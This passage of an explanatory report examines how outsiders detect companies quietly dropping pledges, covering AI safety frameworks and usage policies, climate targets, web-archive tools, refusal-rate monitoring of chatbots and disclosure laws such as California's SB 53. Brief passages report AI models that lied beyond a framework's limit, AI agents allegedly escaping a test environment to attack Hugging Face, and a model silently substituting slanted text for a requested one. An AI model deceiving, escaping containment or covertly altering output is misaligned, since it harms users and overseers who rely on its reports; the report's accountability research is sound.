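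Google most likely edited the page on 4 February, because its blog post about the new principles appeared that day, but the two observations alone don't rule out an earlier date. If Google had edited the page on 31 January, the pledge would have been missing for about four days before the press reported it, rather than a few hours. Any archived copy from the days in between would narrow the range.

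The more often someone saves copies of a page, the more precisely outsiders can date an edit. If the company later restores the text, infrequent copies may miss the change entirely. Suppose a pledge disappears for 30 days. Monthly copies would almost certainly catch the gap, but copies saved every six months, as in Anthropic's archive of its own Transparency Hub, would have only about a 16% chance of catching it (30 days out of 182).

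An outsider who finds text missing should check whether the company moved it before calling it a deletion. According to VICE, Google had only moved its old motto, "Don't be evil", within its code of conduct when news outlets widely reported that the company had deleted it. A website redesign can cause many such false alarms at once, because old addresses may all stop working on the same day. Merging two policies can also cause false alarms. Searching the whole site for an unusual phrase from the missing text will usually find it if the company moved the text without rewriting it.

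A dropped commitment is harder to spot when the whole document has been rewritten. OpenAI revised its entire usage policy in January 2024, so comparison software would have marked most of the text, and the removal of the ban on military use would have been one change among many. It helps to list everything the old version required or prohibited and look for each item in the new one.

The company may be able to explain the change, but the question needs to be specific. A company can answer yes to "Do you still stand by your commitments?" without saying anything that outsiders can check. It is more useful to ask which document now contains the promise, when the old wording stopped applying, and whether the company is doing anything that the old wording would have ruled out. Saving the answer with its date lets an outsider compare it with later statements and conduct. The Intercept could do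 this with OpenAI's two explanations of its military edit, and The Midas Project with Google's first answer about Deep Think.

Evidence that a company has changed its conduct usually takes the longest to appear. Until it does, an outsider can report that the wording changed and what the company said about it, but not whether its conduct changed.

### The tools and how often they check

The Wayback Machine has by far the widest coverage. According to Axios' *Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages* (2026), hundreds of automated programs save more than a billion web addresses a day. They save some pages far more often than others, and a person still has to know which page to check. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Axios that no complete list of published pages exists even for American government websites, so staff have to actively look for changes.

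Most archived copies of any one web page are identical. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* gives the example of a vaccine safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The archive had saved the page 879 times but held only four distinct versions, so someone opening the copies one by one would usually learn nothing new. The Internet Archive's What Changed tool finds removed and modified pages, but it covers government websites, not company ones.

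The Midas Project's Watchtower follows a much smaller set of documents and includes human judgement. It tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Tracking violations matters because a developer can breach a policy without editing it, as xAI did when it released a model that lied more often than its framework allowed. The Midas Project's description of Watchtower doesn't include a checking schedule.

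METR keeps an index of published frontier safety frameworks. An earlier version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had one entry per company and gave the date of the last update for some of them. Readers could see that Anthropic had changed its policy but not what it had changed. The index now links to the individual versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so readers can compare them much more easily. METR does not say how often it checks for changes, and the index does not cover usage policies, company principles or mission statements.

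Open Terms Archive records changes to the terms of online services. Its generative AI collection retrieves 56 English-language documents from 12 services twice a day, so it can date most edits to within about 12 hours. The collection focuses on how AI providers regulate the use of their products, so it is better suited to catching a change to usage rules, such as OpenAI's military edit, than a change to a safety framework.

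| Tool | What it covers | How often it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Public web pages of all kinds | Over a billion addresses a day, but irregularly for any one page |
| Watchtower | Changes to and violations of AI safety policies at major developers | No stated schedule |
| METR's index | Published frontier safety frameworks | No stated schedule |
| Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection | 56 documents from 12 services | Twice a day |

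Open Terms Archive started this collection on 11 November 2025, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made the website edits described earlier, so it can't supply the old wording of those pages. It checks documents twice a day and could date a similar edit precisely today. The project also asks volunteers to restore "failing terms", presumably documents that its software can no longer retrieve, which can happen when a company redesigns its website.

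### Gaps in the archives

Anyone who didn't save a page in time depends on the Wayback Machine having done so. *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all* (2025), from the web-archiving research group WS-DL, reports that 45% of the stories four major Arabic- and English-language news outlets published between 1999 and 2022 had no copy in the Wayback Machine or the other archives tested. The share missing fell from 65% for 1999–2013 to 21% for 2013–2022. A company's policy page may attract less attention than a news story, but it stays online for years, which gives the archive more chances to save it.

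Coverage can also fall suddenly. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown”*, found that the number of copies of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October 2025. Gizmodo reported 1.2 million copies from 1 January to 15 May and 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October. Graham confirmed that some archiving projects broke down in May.

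Those counts average about 89 copies per homepage a day before the breakdown and 11 a day afterwards. An edit to the average homepage would still have been easy to date. But some homepages may have had far fewer copies, and a policy page that is normally copied once a week could go unrecorded for months if its copies fell by a similar proportion.

Some website owners block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s* (Lozo, 2026) cites a count of 241 such sites, including 23 news organisations. The news organisations want to stop AI companies from training models on archived copies of their articles, but the blocks also make old news reports about AI companies' promises harder to find. A company could also block copies of its own policy pages.

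If a company uploads a new PDF to the same address as the old one, the web page that links to it doesn't change, so software that monitors only that page will miss the edit, even if it checks every day. To detect the edit, an outsider has to save copies of the PDF itself. Comparing the copies' checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, shows whether anything has changed, but not what.

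### Targets missing from databases and newspapers

Someone who tracks climate pledges through a database can see an apparent retreat when no company has changed its text. In 2023, Aldy and colleagues traced emission targets at more than 1,000 Russell 3000 companies. They compared CDP's data with the Salata database, which they built from companies' own documents.

| Where the target appeared in 2023 | Share of companies |
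|---|---|
| Both CDP and the Salata database | 39% |
| Only CDP | 3% |
| Only the Salata database | 58% |

Some companies are missing from CDP's data because CDP never sent them a questionnaire, and some answer only in certain years. Others used to disclose their targets through CDP but now do so only in their own publications. To someone who follows only CDP, a company that skips a year or moves its disclosure looks as if it has dropped its target.

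If a company disappears from CDP, its next sustainability report will probably show whether it still has a target. Of the companies with a target in CDP, 93% also appeared in the Salata database, which draws on company reports. These reports were a less complete source in the early 2010s, when the researchers found targets for fewer companies in them than in CDP. Some companies apparently published their targets mainly through CDP, so a study that covers those years needs both sources.

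The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many companies both sources missed. CDP included about 40% of the companies in the Salata database (39 of every 97). If it also included 40% of the companies missing from that database, the 3% found only in CDP would imply that another 4.5% or so, about 45 companies, appear in neither. The real number is probably higher, because companies that publicise a target in one place are more likely to do so in another, and because Aldy and colleagues used CDP's list to look for targets they had overlooked. Both increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

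Newspapers are a much worse source. Aldy and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, search issues of The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and Barron's from 2005 to 2023. It found environmental and climate articles about 374 companies in the index, roughly one in eight, and identified an emission target at 27 of them. The companies' own documents showed targets at another 301.

Even among companies that had received this kind of coverage, the search found only 27 of 328 with targets, or 8%. The model may have missed some mentions in the articles, so the press may have reported somewhat more targets. But reporters who never wrote about a target are unlikely to notice when it disappears. This may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found no news coverage of the 320 companies whose 2020 targets vanished.

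### Testing a model's behaviour

Outsiders can sometimes test an AI company's conduct directly by querying its models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that gives language models the same requests every two weeks and records which ones they refuse. Because the requests stay the same, a change in refusals probably means that the model or its filters have changed.

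AI Watchman asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, such as gun policy and the death penalty. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral style gives a model little reason to refuse apart from the subject itself, and they used the same version of each page throughout. The system then searched the answers for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". GPT-4.1 often refused because a page was too long, so the system tried again with a shortened text before counting a refusal.

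The average refusal rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, which confirmed OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 would refuse fewer requests. Other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 did not become stricter on the subject. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later.

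These percentages are based on very few pages. The 20% for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so the category had only about ten pages. Language models can also respond differently to the same request, so a few new refusals could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues therefore tested four pages 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
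|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (an unrelated comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts with "Abortion", the model didn't repeat the page, but it didn't openly refuse either. If it had explicitly refused this page 88% of the time all along, the probability of seeing no refusal in two earlier rounds would be only about 1% (0.12²), so a real change is more likely than chance.

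The result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows why a single attempt per round is unreliable. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two successive rounds will give different results 37.5% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-4.1 gave mixed results for 173 pages in the study (5.6% of the total), sometimes repeating the text and sometimes refusing.

Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion probably increased, but they couldn't establish that OpenAI had changed its policy, because another update to the system could have had the same effect. A Texas bill restricting abortion medication was in the news that week, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

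AI Watchman also misses refusals that look like cooperation. In February 2025, DeepSeek's model refused when the researchers asked it to repeat a text about Taiwan. By April, it produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count such substitutions in its refusal rate, and newer models increasingly offer summaries or edited versions instead of refusing outright. A falling refusal rate could therefore mean that a company has loosened its restrictions or that the restrictions have become harder to see.

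Running the system every week for a year would cost about $11,180 to $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. Submitting every page 100 times, as in the follow-up test, would raise that to more than $1 million. A cheaper approach is to check every page once and repeat the check only for pages whose results have changed, but this would miss a page that happened to get through even though its refusal rate had risen.

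AI Watchman tracks how companies moderate content, not whether they keep pledges. The same method could test a pledge about how a released model behaves, especially one with a numerical limit. xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK is easy to check this way because it specifies the test and the limit.

### Promises that only insiders can check

Many AI safety pledges concern what happens inside a company, so outsiders can't test them by asking a model questions.

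| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model will refuse to help with weapons | Whether the public model refuses | Whether selected customers get a model with fewer restrictions |
| The company will test models before release | Whether it publishes results | How thorough the tests were, and what it left out |
| It will protect model weights from theft | Very little, unless a theft becomes public | Who has access, and how well the controls work |
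| It will share information about risks | Whether other companies confirm it | What it chose not to share |
| It will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Whether it announces a pause | Whether its own tests show that it should pause |

An AI company's promise to pause is especially hard to check because the company can keep it for years without doing anything. The promise requires action only when a model becomes dangerous enough, and the company usually knows first whether that has happened. Until then, outsiders can't distinguish a company that would pause from one that has privately decided not to.

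People inside a company can sometimes provide evidence that outsiders cannot get by comparing published versions of a policy. Drake Thomas disclosed Anthropic's early discussions of version 3.0 only after the new policy came out. A whistleblower or a leaked document could have revealed those discussions while the old commitment was still in force.

Lawsuits can also make internal documents public. New York State's lawsuit against ExxonMobil revealed how the oil company assessed carbon prices in different countries when it made investment decisions. Aldy and colleagues describe that assessment as fairly systematic. Such documents can therefore show whether a company is doing the work it talks about.

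Accidents can also alert outsiders to a quiet retreat. If OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their testing environment without attacking Hugging Face, the public might never have had reason to question the company's alleged assurances of constant oversight.

An absence of leaks is weak evidence that a company is keeping its word. Employees may risk their jobs by speaking, and the few who know about a particular safeguard may be easy to identify. Those who do speak may have seen only part of the company's work or may have a grievance. A leak that identifies a document, a date or a test result is more useful to outsiders than a general warning, because they can ask the company about it and compare the answer with other employees' accounts.

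## Rules and registries that make a change public

Outsiders would depend less on saved web pages and leaks if someone had to tell them when a pledge changed. Some registries and laws now require this, though they differ in who must be told and how soon.

### SBTi's "commitment removed" mark

Companies that commit to setting a science-based target have 24 months to submit one to SBTi. Until early 2023, SBTi deleted companies that missed the deadline from its public dashboard. In its policies at the time, it assured companies that it would not announce their removal, according to *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025).

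To find the deleted companies, Kaspereit rebuilt the list from copies in the Wayback Machine. The archive had 3,620 copies of the dashboard, but 2,241 lacked the table of companies. The rest were enough for a monthly history starting in September 2015. Kaspereit calculated that a researcher who relied on a single copy could miss up to a quarter of the companies taking part at another date.

On 31 January 2023, SBTi introduced a policy of keeping such companies on the dashboard, marked "commitment removed". SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) describes the mark as a "major disincentive" to making commitments without acting on them. Companies that withdraw their commitments voluntarily get the same mark under SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy*.

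SBTi had published the new policy in November 2022, so companies had about three months to leave without a public record. Few seem to have done so. In February 2023 the number of companies that had silently dropped off the near-term list rose from 68 to 79. Among the companies for which Kaspereit had revenue data, SBTi had marked 333 near-term and 296 long-term commitments as removed by September 2024. Kaspereit wonders whether the managers of these companies overlooked the new policy or were too confident of setting a target in time.

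### The 239 companies marked in March 2024

In March 2024, SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, its largest batch of removals. Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024) reported that all four companies in its headline said they were still pursuing aggressive emission cuts. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) said the company's goals "have not changed since we set them".

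Such replies can be true, because the mark means only that a company committed to set a net-zero target and has no approved one. It doesn't measure the company's emissions. Of the 239 companies, 60% still had near-term targets. Unilever blamed a difference between SBTi's definition of net zero and the one used by the UN's climate science panel. About half the respondents to an SBTi survey of companies with net-zero commitments said scope 3 emissions were too much of a challenge. Some of the 239 may therefore have given up on SBTi's approval but not on net zero.

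More than a year later, only 17 of the 239 companies, or 7%, had since had a net-zero target validated, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025). Trellis asked ten of the others about their plans, and seven did not reply. Unilever said it was still aiming for net zero by 2039.

The marks gave reporters a list of companies to question. Reporters had no such list for the 320 companies whose 2020 targets disappeared from CDP. SBTi also publishes a reason for each removal. According to the company data site Wikirate, SBTi normally posts removals on the first Thursday of the month, so the public should hear of an expired commitment within weeks.

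However, if a company later gets a target approved, SBTi replaces "commitment removed" with "targets set", so the mark is not a permanent record. In June 2024 SBTi also added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, which stopped the Wayback Machine from saving the dashboard. Kaspereit began downloading SBTi's spreadsheet every week to continue the historical record.

Companies can also make a commitment in the name of a subsidiary or brand. Kaspereit found that companies moved commitments up and down the corporate hierarchy more often than expected. If a company closes the brand that made the promise, the commitment may end with it, even though the parent company continues to operate.

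### Targets that SBTi has already approved

A lapse becomes public much more slowly once SBTi has approved a target. SBTi doesn't monitor whether companies are on track, and its *Target Dashboard* directs them to report their progress in their own publications or through CDP. A company can therefore fall far behind and still be listed as having a target set.

SBTi requires companies to review approved targets every five years against its current criteria. In *Forging the Next Chapter*, Smith (2025) gives the example of a company whose targets SBTi published in March 2021. Its review begins at the end of March 2026, and if the targets no longer meet the criteria, it has until the end of March 2027 to submit new ones. SBTi can grant up to 18 more months to a company waiting for a new standard, which would move the deadline to September 2028, seven and a half years after publication.

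In August 2026 SBTi dropped a plan to change a company's status halfway through the 12-month review period. It will now assess the status only at the final deadline, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know* (2026). This spares companies some paperwork, but outsiders may find out that a company has neglected its review about six months later than they would have under the earlier plan.

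In *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard*, Frerichs (2026) announced that SBTi had scheduled more detailed status labels for 24 September 2026. The labels distinguish more stages of the process, but they still show only a company's standing with SBTi, not whether it is cutting emissions.

### Annual reports in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires the companies it covers to describe their time-bound sustainability targets every year, including climate targets, and their progress toward them. The first detailed reporting standards, adopted in 2023, also required companies to disclose changes to their targets. Amendments in 2026 limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, exempting many smaller companies that would have had to report.

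An annual report can be slow to reveal a change. If a company drops a target in January and publishes its report for that year the following March, the public may wait 14 months. But the report carries a date, and readers can compare it with the previous year's. A rule that explicitly covers targets also fills a gap in older disclosure laws. Jiang and colleagues found that more targets disappeared in countries with those older laws than in countries without them.

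The United States came close to imposing a similar duty. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule that would have required companies to report yearly progress on any climate target that materially affected their business. The SEC suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in March 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026).

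On 29 May 2026 the SEC (2026) formally proposed to rescind the rule, calling it overly burdensome and costly. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove all the climate-specific provisions but keep the general duty to tell investors about matters important to the business. The company would usually be the first to judge whether a dropped climate target is that important.

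Without the SEC's climate risk disclosure rule, outsiders will not get a yearly entry on each important target in a public filing that the company cannot later overwrite. No existing records are lost, because the rule never took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Moves to Scrap Biden-Era Rule on Climate Risk Disclosures* (2026) noted. American companies can still announce a target in a sustainability report and end it on a web page.

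This makes voluntary sources such as CDP more important. The private equity firm Permira bought a majority stake in CDP's data business in June 2026, but the sale gave companies no new duty to report a dropped target.

The sale may affect who can use the old answers, which outsiders need as a baseline. CDP's data agreement already prevented Jiang and colleagues from naming the companies whose targets had disappeared. A commercial owner may invest in better data, but it also has a reason to charge for the old answers or restrict their publication.

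### Notice rules for AI safety frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

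If such a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amended act has the same 30-day rule.

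So does Illinois's SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Parts of that law take effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties concerning frameworks and audits do not begin until a year later.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a code of practice. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to send framework updates to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

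| Rule | Applies to frameworks from | Trigger | Who hears, and how soon | What the developer must explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Material modification | The public, within 30 days | Its justification for the change |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Material modification | The public, within 30 days | Its justification for the change |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Material modification | The public, within 30 days | Its justification for the change |
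| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Any update | The AI Office, within five business days | How and why it changed the framework, in a changelog |

The European regulator learns of a change sooner and gets the full text, but the public may not see it. Signatories only have to publish a summary of their framework, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. People without access to the AI Office's files may therefore learn more from a notice written to meet California's rules.

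### Penalties and audits

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making certain misleading statements or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Before the law, a company that broke its own framework risked at most some bad publicity.

New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. The version signed in December 2025 set a maximum of $3 million for later violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

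These sums are small for the companies concerned. The Midas Project compares California's maximum with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion turnover, the limit would be $600 million. But that fine is for breaching the Act, and a signatory that departs from the code might argue that it complied with the Act in another way.

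Illinois adds an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or deviated from them in important ways. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

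This kind of audit could have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company and its critics interpreted the same framework differently. But it takes place only once a year, so it would come too late to stop a release. It also does little to stop a company from weakening its own standard, because the company can still pass an audit against the weaker one.

### What a company can still change quietly

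California's law doesn't define which changes count as material, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. When Anthropic narrowed its protection against theft by insiders in May 2025, it called the change "a minor revision" but explained it anyway. A less open company could call a similar change minor, and therefore not material, to avoid publishing a justification.

The 30-day deadline can also fall after the time when notice would be most useful. Anthropic made that change on 14 May and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. If California's rule had applied, the company could have waited until 13 June, 22 days after the release, to publish a notice. Until then, the public could have been judging the model's safeguards by a standard the company had already replaced. California does require a report on risk assessments by the time a new model comes out, and a careful reader might spot such a change there.

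California also doesn't require developers to mark what they have deleted or keep the old version online. Developers can justify a whole rewrite in general terms, so outsiders need a copy of the old version to see which promises were removed. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information removed, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

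These laws would not cover many of the pledges that AI companies have dropped. California's rule covers only the framework for catastrophic risks, while OpenAI's ban on military uses was in its usage policies and Google's promise on weapons was in its AI principles. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition expressly excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It also doesn't cover a promise to research bias, like the one that temporarily disappeared from Anthropic's website.

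Employees who report a problem also get only some protection. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. An employee who learned that the company was considering weakening a voluntary promise would often have neither to report. The provision also doesn't cover telling a journalist.

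### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary document. The Midas Project objects that the compliance framework is much less detailed than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In its view, only this vague framework has legal force, and it leaves Anthropic wide discretion.

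When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the document explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, setting out what it considered best practice even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

Anthropic has an ordinary legal reason to keep its RSP separate from its legal framework. Under the original RSP, it once finished a round of tests three days late. If it had adopted that policy as its legal framework, a similar lapse today could expose it to a fine. A company has good reason to commit to less in a document it must legally obey, much as companies that had to prove their environmental claims deleted some of them. If the law had required a single document, Anthropic might have removed commitments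 from the RSP.

But the arrangement largely defeats the purpose of the notice rule. In February 2026, when California's law was already in force, Anthropic ended its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP. If only the compliance framework counts as the legal document, Anthropic could have made that change without publishing a justification. It announced and explained the new version voluntarily.

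California could argue that the law also covers the RSP. The law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP appears to fit that description. But the law refers to a developer's framework in the singular, and Anthropic has designated another document as its framework. Until a court or the Attorney General takes a position, a developer can plausibly treat its voluntary policy as exempt from the notice rule.

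A separate clause may offer some protection. It bars developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic secretly stopped following the RSP but left it on its website, it might violate this clause. If it quietly deleted the promise first, the text would be accurate and the clause would probably not apply. The law therefore gives a company a reason to update the page when it abandons a voluntary promise, but does not require it to announce the change.

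California's notice rule would not have preserved the commitment to pause even if it had covered the RSP. Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.0 and justify it within 30 days, and it did both at once. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require anyone to approve the change. After that, Anthropic would have had to comply only with the weaker text.

The Midas Project wants minimum standards that companies don't write themselves. Its model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules for company accounts under the SEC's supervision. It also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, under which governments would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how to meet them.

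Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended the lack of detailed requirements in California's law, arguing that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. That argument is weaker against a rule that only limits retreat from existing safeguards. For example, a law could make a developer wait 30 days after announcing a weaker safeguard before relying on it. Legislators would not need to know which safeguard is best, and outsiders could object before the next release. But a fixed delay could keep a developer from quickly replacing a safeguard that doesn't work. The law would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which companies would have an incentive to stretch.

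The state rules may not last. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement to publish a safety framework. If Congress followed that recommendation, American developers could again change their frameworks without having to tell the public.
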